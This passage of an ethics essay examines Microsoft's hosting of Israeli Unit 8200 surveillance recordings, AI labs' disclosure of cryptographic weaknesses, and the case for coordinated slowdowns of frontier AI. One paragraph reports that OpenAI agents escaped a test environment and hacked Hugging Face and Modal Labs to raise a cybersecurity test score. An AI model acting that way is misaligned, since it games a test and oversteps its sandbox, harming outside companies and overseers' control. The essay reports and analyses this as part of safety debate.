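But the promise only partly explains Microsoft's ignorance. Like the first review, the second didn't examine the content. It relied on the company's own business data, and within six weeks it found enough to act on. Microsoft already had most of those records in May. Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft couldn't access, and that information must have helped the investigators decide where to look. Still, Microsoft knew that its customer was an intelligence agency, and its engineers were reportedly building a separate area of Azure for it. Microsoft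 could easily have asked what the storage was for without opening a file, so it has a weak excuse for not knowing, as Nvidia does with its chips.

The first review also depended on what employees were willing to say. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) suggests that the review cleared Microsoft partly because the best-informed employees disclosed the least. Some may have had no choice, since staff with an Israeli security clearance may be legally barred from telling headquarters what they are working on. Microsoft is now reviewing how it manages clearances. It would be safer to turn down any intelligence contract whose purpose nobody at headquarters is allowed to know.

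### Did Microsoft cause the harm, contribute to it or merely have a link to it?

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are the main international standard for cases like this. They aren't legally binding, but Microsoft says it follows them. They distinguish three ways a business can be involved in harm. A factory that poisons a village's river *causes* harm. A clothing brand *contributes* to harm if it doubles an order at the last minute, knowing the supplier will make its workers stay all night. If the supplier secretly passes the sewing to children, against the brand's instructions, the harm is only *directly linked* to the brand's products.

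How a company should respond depends on which of these applies, as a draft guide by Debevoise and Enodo (2017) explains. The table applies the distinction to Microsoft.

| Involvement | What would have to be true | What Microsoft should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causing | Microsoft's own conduct was enough to violate people's rights | Stop, prevent a repeat and provide a remedy |
| Contributing | Microsoft helped or encouraged the unit to violate them | Stop helping, provide a remedy for its share, and use its leverage to reduce the remaining harm |
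| Direct link | The unit misused an ordinary service without Microsoft's help | Use its leverage, and try to gain more if it has too little |

Leverage is a firm's ability to change another party's harmful conduct. Microsoft, for example, could threaten to withdraw a service, and could strengthen that threat by agreeing on common terms with other cloud providers.

The first reading is the least convincing, because Unit 8200 intercepted the calls and decided what to do with them. A complaint to Ireland's data regulator by the campaign group Ekō comes closest to it, alleging that Microsoft itself "unlawfully processed personal data", according to Al-Monitor's *Microsoft faces complaint in EU over Israeli surveillance data* (2025). If storing someone's private calls is itself a violation, the server's owner may be responsible for more than helping Unit 8200.

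By Microsoft's account, it was only directly linked to the surveillance. It had a standard commercial relationship with the ministry, and its terms of service prohibited mass surveillance. Its response fits this reading fairly well, since it raised the matter with the ministry, disabled the services and gave the ministry a chance to show it had followed the rules.

If +972 Magazine's account is right, however, Microsoft contributed to the harm. John Ruggie, the political scientist who drafted the Guiding Principles, wrote in 2017 that there is no sharp line between being directly linked to a harm and contributing to it. He thought it mattered how far a company had enabled the harm, whether it should have known about it, and how well it had responded. By the magazine's account, Microsoft did a great deal to enable the surveillance. Its storage reportedly let the unit move from recording suspects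 to recording a whole population, and a dedicated team of Microsoft engineers, some of them veterans of the unit, worked with it. Executives in Seattle may have known nothing about the recordings, but a company acts through its staff, including those in Israel.

Contribution therefore seems the better reading, though a court that heard the witnesses might disagree. If so, Microsoft would owe a remedy, but none of its five reforms offers anything to the people whose calls the unit recorded. Compensating them individually would be almost impossible, because Microsoft would have to listen to the recordings to find out who they were. But it could publish its lawyers' findings and give regulators its business records without identifying the victims.

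### When should a company end the relationship?

Under the Guiding Principles, a company that discovers abuse should first use its leverage, and should consider leaving if it has too little and can't get more. Ruggie (2016) wrote in a letter about supply chains that ending the relationship must be an option, particularly when abuses are severe and there is no progress within a reasonable time. The company should also consider whether leaving would itself harm people.

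Microsoft withdrew some services and kept providing others, which is defensible if the others have nothing to do with surveillance. Protecting an Israeli power station from hackers, for example, doesn't help anyone listen to phone calls. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, asks whether a company that objects to surveillance on Azure should also worry about Word or Windows. It probably needn't worry much, because a spy agency gains little from Word that it couldn't quickly get elsewhere. AI translation is more concerning because it could help an officer who reads only Hebrew to search millions of Arabic conversations. Microsoft's summary doesn't identify the units that still have it.

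Withdrawing service from the app Al Munasseq could harm Palestinians, who use it to apply to the Israeli authorities for permits to travel, work or get medical treatment. Applicants also submit photographs and fingerprints through the app. On 7 December 2026 Ekō and a Dutch organisation asked the data-protection authority in the Netherlands to investigate Microsoft for hosting it, according to Novara Media's *Microsoft Hosts Israeli App Used to Enforce Apartheid Against Palestinians* (2026). Microsoft said it would look into the allegations and answer regulators' questions.

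If Microsoft switched off the Al Munasseq app tonight, a woman who needs a permit for chemotherapy next week might miss her treatment. The Israeli agency that runs the app says it is voluntary and every service is available in other ways. If that is true, Microsoft could withdraw without hurting her. If the app is compulsory in practice, as the campaigners say, the surveillance is worse, but Microsoft would have to give notice and make sure another way to apply was working before it withdrew.

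### Is leverage enough to make a firm responsible?

Under the Guiding Principles, leverage determines what a company must do once it is involved in harm, but having leverage doesn't make it involved. This resembles the view that the man with the only rope has the same duty as everyone else, and that having the rope only makes him the one who carries it out.

Before 2011, many people wanted a company's leverage over others to give it more responsibility. The UN Global Compact, a voluntary scheme for businesses, had asked companies to support human rights within their "sphere of influence". Ruggie (2008), in *Clarifying the Concepts of "Sphere of influence" and "Complicity"*, rejected the phrase as too broad and ambiguous because it covered both the harm a company does and its power over others who do harm. Lehr and Jenkins wrote in *Business and human rights* (2007), while working for Ruggie: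 "Influence by itself cannot serve as the basis for assigning corporate responsibility."

Suppose a mining company pays half of a poor country's taxes. It could probably persuade the government to repair its prisons, but it seems odd to hold the company responsible for every prison in the country. Ruggie also worried about what governments would do if influence were enough to make a company responsible. This government could stop funding a clinic near the mine and wait for the company to pay for it.

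The legal scholar Stepan Wood (2011) defends a narrower version in *An Argument for Leverage-Based Business Responsibility for Human Rights*. He argues that a company can have a responsibility to use its leverage even if it did nothing to bring about the abuse. This responsibility arises only if the threat to human rights is substantial, the company has a morally significant connection to the victim or the abuser, and it can make a real difference at modest cost.

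These conditions deal with much of Ruggie's worry. The mining company wouldn't have to rebuild the prisons, though it might have to object if the government jailed a union leader for organising its miners. The weak point is the "morally significant connection", because people who disagree about whether a company is responsible will probably also disagree about whether it has such a connection.

The dispute hardly mattered while the recordings were on Azure, because Microsoft had a direct link to them. It matters more now that they have been moved. Microsoft still sells other products to the ministry, whose contract is due for renewal at the end of 2026. Under the Guiding Principles, Microsoft doesn't have to use the negotiations to object to surveillance on another company's servers. Wood's account could require it to object, since the ministry is its customer and raising the subject would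 take little effort. But objecting may not achieve much. Globes reports that Israel's defence units have already moved a large part of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple applications such as desktop software.

### What if a rival takes the customer?

After the Guardian's first report, Unit 8200 quickly moved its recordings out of the Netherlands, reportedly to Amazon Web Services, according to The American Israelite's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli military unit over mass surveillance allegations*. Amazon did not comment. Berger notes that Israeli military officials told reporters the unit had backed up its data before losing access and that its operations were not damaged. The officials had reason to say this even if it was false, but there is no public evidence that anyone's calls became more private.

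The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of situation in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). In his example, a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He agrees that his country shouldn't do the research but says, correctly, that somebody else will take the job if he refuses. People similarly defended British arms sales to South Africa by arguing that France would sell the weapons if Britain didn't.

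Glover distinguished this from the excuse that one's own share of a harm is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village of a hundred people, and each steals one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice what any one bandit took, but they all go hungry again. Glover argued that an unnoticeable harm still counts as a fraction of a noticeable one. His argument counts against a company that excuses itself by saying it stored only a few minutes of each person's calls, but not against one that says a rival would have stored the same minutes.

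Glover judged actions mainly by their consequences, so he accepted that "someone else will do it" is sometimes a good argument. But he thought people were too quick to use it, because they overlooked how a refusal can influence others.

One reply is that responsibility doesn't depend only on consequences. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argued that people are accountable for wrongs they intentionally take part in, even if their own part made no difference. A getaway driver is still accountable for a robbery if the gang had another driver ready. Whether Microsoft was complicit in this sense before August 2025 depends on what its staff knew. After the Guardian's report, the company would have been complicit if it had kept storing the recordings, even if Amazon was willing to store them instead.

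Microsoft had to stop because providing the service made it complicit, but a man in Hebron whose calls have moved from one American company to another is as exposed as he was before. A company is still wrong to take part when another would replace it, though there is then good reason to doubt that its refusal protects anyone.

A refusal can still help if it causes delay. At hypothetical connection speeds, copying 11,500 terabytes would take about 11 days at 100 gigabits per second and about 106 days at 10 gigabits per second. If the unit had begun on 7 August at the slower speed, more than half the data in the Netherlands would not yet have been copied when Microsoft acted on 25 September.

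The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025) describes leaked screenshots that purport to show Microsoft raising the ministry's limits on data transfers in August, before the company began its second review. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which complained to the Irish regulator, says the ministry couldn't have moved so much data so fast without this help. Microsoft replied that customers own their data and that moving it was the customer's choice.

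Microsoft's reply does not answer the allegation, because the ministry could choose to move the data and still depend on Microsoft to speed up the transfer. For a few days, Microsoft may have been the only party able to slow the transfer of the recordings. It could have done so without reading or confiscating anything, by leaving the limits unchanged until it had investigated. If the allegation is true, Microsoft gave up its best chance to protect anyone. An employee may have approved the increase as a routine request, but that would only show that nobody had warned the staff who handled such requests.

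A refusal can also set a precedent. Berger reports that Israeli journalists called Microsoft's withdrawal of service the first time a major American technology company had openly imposed sanctions on Israel. Amazon's employees and investors can now ask why their company won't do the same. This has had little visible effect so far. The digital-rights group EFF says Amazon didn't acknowledge its request for information.

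Even a modest chance of influencing competitors can make a refusal worthwhile. Suppose a surveillance programme leads to 1,000 wrongful arrests a year. If its cloud provider withdraws, there is an 80% chance that a rival restores the service after a month's interruption and a 20% chance that every rival refuses and the programme ends. On average, withdrawing prevents about 267 wrongful arrests in the first year, and three-quarters of that benefit comes from the chance that every rival refuses. If Microsoft and Amazon each justify providing the service on the grounds that the other would do so anyway, that chance disappears. Competing AI developers face the same problem when each considers slowing down.

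The precedent may also harm the people it was meant to protect. Berger warns that security agencies may stop relying on private companies that can cut them off, especially foreign ones. They could build their own data centres, where no outside company could refuse them service, or choose a provider that has promised not to. Israel may already have chosen such a provider. Globes reports that people in the industry believe Amazon's and Google's contracts with the government make it hard for them to cancel unilaterally. If so, the recordings have moved from a company that could withdraw its service to one that may have given up much of its power to do so.

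Microsoft could not have prevented this by keeping the recordings, because leverage it was never willing to use would have had no effect. But a company that can refuse only once should prepare first, and Microsoft could have frozen the transfer limits and asked Amazon and Google whether they would take the data. Amazon can't claim to be a mere replacement, because since August 2025 it has had at least as much public warning about these recordings as Microsoft had when it ordered its second review.

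## Weaknesses in internet cryptography: what is owed to people no one can identify

Unit 8200 recorded a particular population, even if Microsoft couldn't have named anyone in it, but a flaw in cryptography can affect almost anyone. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and medical records secret and lets a phone check that it is connected to the owner's bank. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI found that some of it was weaker than the public knew. If attackers ever exploit the weaknesses, they will hurt some people badly, but nobody can say whom, and most people will never notice.

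### What the companies revealed

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

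The public had first heard of the discoveries three days earlier. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, urged the owners of the country's most sensitive networks to switch faster. The same day, it and two other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and said people generally didn't need to worry about their bank accounts.

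Many people worried anyway. Anthropic had published unrelated research on post-quantum cryptography on 30 November, and readers confused the two. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that even security experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was. Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity shares soared. A US official told them, "Bank accounts are not being drained. People don't need to hoard food."

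Reuters reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused their work on cryptography (Constantin, 2026, *NSA AI cryptography curbs*). The NSA is considering rules that could require researchers to have security clearances and give the agency a first look at their findings, according to two people familiar with the plan (Geo News, 2026, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*).

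### Why silence and warnings can both do harm

Staying silent about a weakness is harmful even if no attacker has found it yet. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Suppose a clinic sends a patient her HIV result today and a foreign spy agency stores the encrypted message. If the agency learns to break the encryption in 2031, it can read the result, even if the clinic switched to safer encryption in 2030. Every month of silence therefore adds to the messages that nobody can protect afterwards.

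But a warning also alerts attackers that a weakness exists. A researcher who knows this will search for longer, and official advice about what to replace first may suggest where to look. Publishing the method would remove the need to search.

The best choice depends on who is faster. In this example, all the figures are invented and count months from today.

| What the company does | Attackers can exploit the flaw | Large bank has switched | Small hospital has switched |
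|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 48 | 60 | 72 |
| Warns without details | 36 | 12 | 30 |
| Publishes everything | 6 | 4 | 24 |

If the company says nothing, the bank is exposed for a year and the hospital for two. If it publishes everything, the bank is safe but the hospital is exposed for 18 months. Only a warning without details protects both. It works because a safe replacement already exists, and the hospital can install it without knowing what is wrong with the old system. If there were no replacement, the same warning would frighten people without helping them.

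Vagueness also does harm. A hospital with 200 systems can't tell which to fix first. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes the speculation that resulted, including fears that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks. The privacy researcher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, worries that panic will lead to rushed upgrades, which cost more than planned ones and can take important systems down.

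The companies' own schedule gives the public one useful clue about urgency. Britain asks organisations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, and didn't change that date after the discovery. The two companies that know most about the weaknesses intend to finish about three and a half years sooner. They have more money and engineers than a hospital, so not every hospital has to match them, but a manager who had planned to start in 2029 should probably reconsider.

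### Whom should a company tell first?

A company doesn't have to choose between telling everyone and telling nobody.

| Who hears first | What they can do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| One government | Protect its own networks and warn others | It may use the flaw for spying, or neglect foreigners |
| All governments | Protect their own people | At least one will probably leak or exploit it |
| Standards bodies and outside experts | Check the finding and set dates for retiring old algorithms | They can't make anyone upgrade |
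| The public, without details | Switch to an existing replacement | Panic, and a hint to attackers |
| The public, in full | Check the claim and fix the riskiest systems first | Attackers learn the same things |

Telling one government is quick and fairly secure, and the US government was the obvious choice for two American companies. But the NSA has a reason to keep weaknesses secret, because it could use them to read other countries' messages. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about these weaknesses, which nobody without access to classified information can answer. Its conduct in this case counts somewhat against the suspicion, because it warned the public sooner than even the companies had expected, according to an Axios report summarised in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026).

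People in other countries still depended on what the US government decided to share. Britain learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. The US government is the only one the companies mention telling, so countries that are not close US allies may have had to wait for the public notice.

Telling every government at once would be fairer but much more dangerous. If each of the United Nations' 193 members had a 1% chance of leaking or exploiting the flaw, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 86%. Several of them run large hacking operations, so the real figure is probably higher.

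Outside experts are a better group to add. In November Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers its work on post-quantum cryptography, and the new Cryptography Incident Review Group assessed it. The group found no practical break of the standards in use, and its analysis came out alongside Anthropic's findings. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) praises this process and blames the panic on people who wouldn't wait for the disclosure. Anthropic was even more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks in detail because neither affected any system in use.

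The December weaknesses affect systems in use, so publishing details is riskier. But experts can check a finding without publishing it. Soghoian understands that those who know about the December finding are sworn to secrecy, and argues that cryptographers should be briefed and free to speak. He also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US civilian standards, to speak for the government instead of the NSA. NIST's statement on 3 December named no algorithms, though it promised a faster timetable for retiring older ones. Letting briefed cryptographers say how urgent the problem is, while keeping the method secret, would help people who distrust the NSA and reveal little to attackers.

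Some companies also learned before the public did. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, said his firm had been briefed. Briefing Cloudflare early is easy to defend because it carries a large amount of web traffic, so its upgrades protect many people who have never heard of it.

The two companies have announced no date for naming the affected algorithms, although Anthropic gives software maintainers a deadline before it publishes an ordinary flaw. The companies found the weaknesses separately, which suggests that another laboratory could find them too, but one with weaker models may need longer. The cryptographer Goldwasser (2026) similarly says in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that we can't assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. She wants careful disclosure but no slowdown in research. She has an interest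 in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her point about secrecy doesn't depend on that interest. If others will eventually discover a weakness, defenders benefit from keeping it secret only when they use the extra time.

### One certain death or a small risk to a thousand people

Philosophers distinguish identified victims, whom we can pick out in advance, from statistical victims, who we know or expect will exist, though we don't know who they are. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1968 that strangers will send money if a little girl needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas, but hardly anyone will cry if a tax shortfall makes hospitals slightly worse and a few more people die.

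*Identified versus Statistical Lives* (2015), a collection edited by I. Glenn Cohen, Norman Daniels and Nir Eyal, examines whether feeling more for identified people than for statistical ones is a bias or reflects something that matters morally. In one chapter, the psychologist Deborah Small discusses why a single identified person attracts more sympathy than a statistic. That explains donations, but it doesn't establish what a company or government should do.

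Suppose a doctor has one vial of antidote, and her patient will certainly die without all of it. Another 1,000 people have each swallowed a capsule from a batch in which exactly two contained a slow poison, and nobody knows who took those two. The doctor could dilute the vial and treat all 1,000. If she doesn't, each of them has a 0.2% risk of death, and two will die.

On an expected-value view, the doctor should choose whatever saves the most lives on average, whether or not the people saved can be identified. Treating the thousand saves two and treating the patient saves one, so she should treat the thousand.

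In T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an action is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one somebody could reasonably reject. We compare people's objections one at a time, so many small objections don't add up to a big one. The theory leaves open whether to judge an objection before or after we know how things turn out.

If we judge objections by the risk each person faces beforehand, the patient can object that he faces certain death, while the strongest objection on the other side comes from someone with a 1 in 500 chance of dying. The patient's objection is 500 times as strong, so by this standard the doctor should save him, even though two others will die.

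If we judge by the outcome, two of the thousand die, and each loses as much as the patient would have, even though each one's risk was small beforehand. Sophia Reibetanz argued in 1998 that if we know a principle will lead to somebody's death, we should count that loss in full, even if we can't say who will die. On this view, each of the two has as strong an objection as the patient. If the larger number then breaks the tie, as many contractualists allow, the doctor should treat the thousand.

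Johann Frick defends judging objections beforehand in "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015). In one of his examples, a virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of death. Any loving parent might well choose the second for her own child. But about 1,000 children will then die, and anyone who judges objections afterwards has to forbid the second vaccine because a death outweighs a paralysed leg. That seems too strict. It would also count against air travel, which lets people go on holiday but occasionally kills someone on the ground.

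The opposite difficulty for Frick's view is that identifying the victims can change whom the doctor should save. If a quick blood test shows that Ana and Ben took the poisoned capsules, their risk rises from 0.2% to 100%, and on his view the doctor should save them instead of the patient. But the test changes only what she knows, since the poison was already in their bodies. If she wanted to save the patient, she would have a reason not to order the test. Some critics, including Nir Eyal, doubt that concentrating a risk on one person strengthens that person's claim at all.

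Frick argues that we must be able to justify each stage of a plan when we reach it. Even if everyone would gain on average from a lottery that picks one person for deadly medical experiments, nobody could justify the experiments to the person who lost. Similarly, keeping quiet about the details may be justifiable to everyone today, but if Anthropic and OpenAI learn next month that attackers are targeting a particular hospital, they have to reconsider. They can't justify their silence to its patients by pointing out that the policy was fair when nobody knew whom it would hurt.

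### When everybody is in the same batch

The doctor knew that exactly two people would die. The harm from a flaw in widely used cryptography may be less predictable, because the same discovery could expose everyone at once. The table shows different ways of spreading the risk across the thousand people, with the average kept at two deaths. We also assume that the view that judges objections afterwards discounts them by the chance that anyone will have one.

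| The danger to the thousand | Chance that at least one dies | Expected value | Contractualism judged before | Contractualism judged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly two capsules contain poison | 100% | Treat the thousand | Save the patient | Treat the thousand |
| Each capsule has its own 0.2% chance of containing poison | 86% | Treat the thousand | Save the patient | Close to a tie |
| There is a 0.2% chance that every capsule contains poison | 0.2% | Treat the thousand | Save the patient | Save the patient |

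In the last row, there is a 1 in 500 chance that all of the thousand will have a complaint, and otherwise none will. Judging afterwards then favours the patient. This is a problem for the view, because its appeal was that it took statistical victims seriously, yet it gives least weight to the kind of disaster that a shared flaw could cause.

Expected value works better here, though counting victims can still understate the danger. Other hospitals can take the patients if thieves break into one hospital a week, but not if they break into every hospital on the same night. Widely shared cryptography therefore needs more protection than the average number of victims suggests.

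### Naming the algorithm

In the doctor's choice, only one side could be identified by name. When a company decides how much to disclose, usually no one affected can be identified. The views can still conflict, because some people would bear more of the risk than others.

Suppose naming the affected algorithm would help 10 million customers of well-run organisations, because those organisations could fix the right systems first, but would harm 10,000 patients of small hospitals whose equipment is too old to upgrade quickly. The figures are invented and show each person's chance of having their medical records stolen.

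| | Risk if the company stays vague | Risk if it names the algorithm | Change in expected victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million customers | 0.03% | 0.01% | 2,000 fewer |
| 10,000 patients | 1% | 3% | 200 more |

An expected-value view favours naming the algorithm, because that would result in 1,800 fewer victims. Contractualism applied beforehand, to each person's risk, favours staying vague, because naming the algorithm would raise each patient's risk by two percentage points and lower each customer's by only 0.02 percentage points. Contractualism applied afterwards, to the losses people actually suffer, favours naming it, because either choice would almost certainly produce victims, each would lose the same thing, and naming would produce fewer of them.

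The patients have a good objection to naming the algorithm now. But if the company first pays to replace the old equipment, or persuades a government to, it can then name the algorithm without making those patients worse off. That would be acceptable on all three views, provided it doesn't take so long that the customers suffer in the meantime. So the people who will find it hardest to switch should get help before the details come out, and the companies should already be working out who those people are.

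### To whom does the company owe the duty?

Like the jam maker who doesn't know which jar contains glass, the companies can't identify the people to whom they would owe a special duty. There are three ways to respond.

On one view, the company owes a duty to each person at risk, even if it can identify her only by a description such as "anyone whose records this algorithm protects". The law has long allowed this. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman in Scotland said she had fallen ill after finding a decomposed snail in a bottle of ginger beer that a friend had bought her. The House of Lords held that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to whoever will drink its product, even if it doesn't know who that will be.

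If this is right, everybody at risk can ask the company to justify what it did, including people in countries it never told. Each person has only a small claim on the company, but publishing a notice takes little effort. The comparison with ginger beer is limited, because the manufacturer put the bottle on sale, whereas the weaknesses "have always existed", as Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out. The comparison fits better if thieves steal the companies' notes and use them, and the same would be true of Anthropic's list of software flaws.

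Another view is that the company owes the duty to the public as a body. Public nuisance law is roughly similar. If someone blocks a highway, the attorney general can sue on behalf of the public, but an ordinary driver generally can't unless she suffered special damage. On this view, the complaint would belong to whoever represents the public, and any payment could go towards a shared remedy such as new equipment for hospitals.

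This comes closest to what Anthropic and OpenAI did, since they told a government and let it help decide what the public should hear. But people all over the world use internet cryptography, and the NSA represents only Americans. Telling the US government can fulfill a duty to the American public, if that government then acts, but not a duty to everyone else.

On the remaining view, the company has a duty but owes it to no one in particular. Most people think it would be wrong to burn the last copy of a great novel, even if nobody has a right to read it. If keeping cryptography safe is like that, a company that stays silent about a weakness acts wrongly without wronging anybody. Regulators could fine it and journalists could criticise it, but nobody could demand an apology or compensation as a victim.

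This view is hard to believe once someone is hurt, although it avoids having to find a claimant among billions of people. The woman whose HIV result appears online in 2031 is identifiable and has suffered a specific loss. If the companies could easily have prevented it but carelessly did not, she has a complaint against them that a stranger who merely disapproves of them does not have. The first view explains this best. The companies owed her reasonable care all along, though not a guarantee, because they owed it to anyone who fit a certain description and she turned out to fit it.

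### Who could claim compensation?

If a company does wrong each person it puts at risk, it could compensate all of them for the risk or only the victims for their losses. Suppose its carelessness gives each of 100 million people an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of losing £5,000. Paying everyone for the risk would mean 50p each, or £50 million in total. Fully compensating the roughly 10,000 people who lose money would also come to about £50 million. Compensating the victims is plainly better, because nobody needs the 50p and a victim who received only that would still be £4,999.50 short.

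American courts also prefer to wait until harm has occurred, as Cohen explores in his own chapter of the 2015 collection. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court let the 1,853 whose reports had gone to businesses seek damages for the error. The other 6,332 could not, because a risk of future harm was not enough by itself to support a claim for damages. The Court noted that a person exposed to a risk might still ask a court to order the company to prevent the harm.

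Waiting works badly for cryptography, because thieves don't reveal how they got in. By 2031 the woman with the HIV result may be unable to prove that anyone used this weakness, or that an earlier warning would have protected her. A fund could help by paying victims without requiring proof that anyone used the weakness. To judge whether an earlier warning would have protected her, a court would need to know when the companies found the weakness and whom they told. They say they reported it promptly, but they are withholding the exact dates, so no outsider can check. They may have good reasons to keep the dates from attackers and rivals, but they could lodge a sealed record with a court or an independent body now, for a judge to open if someone later claims that they waited too long.

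## Slowing frontier development: when no firm can protect everyone alone

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can decide how fast the whole industry builds more capable AI, though each could decide how much to reveal about the weaknesses it had found in cryptography. During 2026, leaders and staff at several frontier developers warned that the pace was becoming dangerous and that no company could slow it alone. If they are right, nobody has sole capacity. The developers may still have joint ability, meaning that together they could prevent a harm that none of them could prevent alone, but it is harder to say who has a duty to use that ability.

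### The proposals

The main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps to build a better one until their capabilities exceed anyone's ability to control them. On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers published a letter about this risk, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,171 listed signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not ask for a pause. They wanted an international effort because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down by itself.

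A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment. The agents hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, and Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company's largest planned runs of one kind of training were still on hold.

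In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, each developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Second, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that leaders of other large AI companies backed the call.

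*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law for frontier developers. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each company, and would let the government block risky training. A developer with a much stronger new model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable".

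The same day, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. But Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a developer that ignored it.

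### Critics and lawsuits

Some critics think the companies are asking for too much regulation. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026), meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception for the plan outside Anthropic. In September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

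Others think the companies are offering far too little. After Amodei published an earlier policy essay in June, Amadori of the campaign group ControlAI objected that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, not just its release. In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five developers to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and cites the companies' own warnings.

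Also in November, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement's central charge is that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. In 2023, the company had promised to stop training stronger models if its safeguards fell behind.

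### Why a firm that slows down alone protects few people

A developer can prevent its own agents from breaking out of a test, and it must do so whether or not its rivals are careful. Only OpenAI could control the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so it had good reason to pause even if nobody joined it. The July letter describes a different danger, that a developer may train a model nobody can control. This could still happen if OpenAI stopped while Google, Anthropic and Meta carried on. A commentary by Downes (2026), also titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quotes Anthropic making this point about itself, saying that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is".

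Axios called the developers' position a classic prisoner's dilemma. That may be right, but there is a more hopeful possibility. Suppose two developers, Ash and Elm, are the only ones. If both race or both slow down, each earns 10. If only one races, it earns 14 and the other earns 4. We then subtract what each expects to lose from an AI disaster. In the prisoner's dilemma, each loses 2 if one races and 4 if both do. In the more hopeful version, each loses 6 if one races and 8 if both do. The figures are invented, and the table gives Ash's result first.

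| What they do | Each expects to lose little from a disaster | Each expects to lose a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Ash slows down, Elm races | 2, 12 | −2, 8 |
| Ash races, Elm slows down | 12, 2 | 8, −2 |
| Both race | 6, 6 | 2, 2 |

The first version is a prisoner's dilemma. Ash does better by racing no matter what Elm does. It gets 12 instead of 10 if Elm slows down, and 6 instead of 2 if Elm races. Elm reasons the same way, so both race and get 6 each, although both could have had 10 by slowing down.

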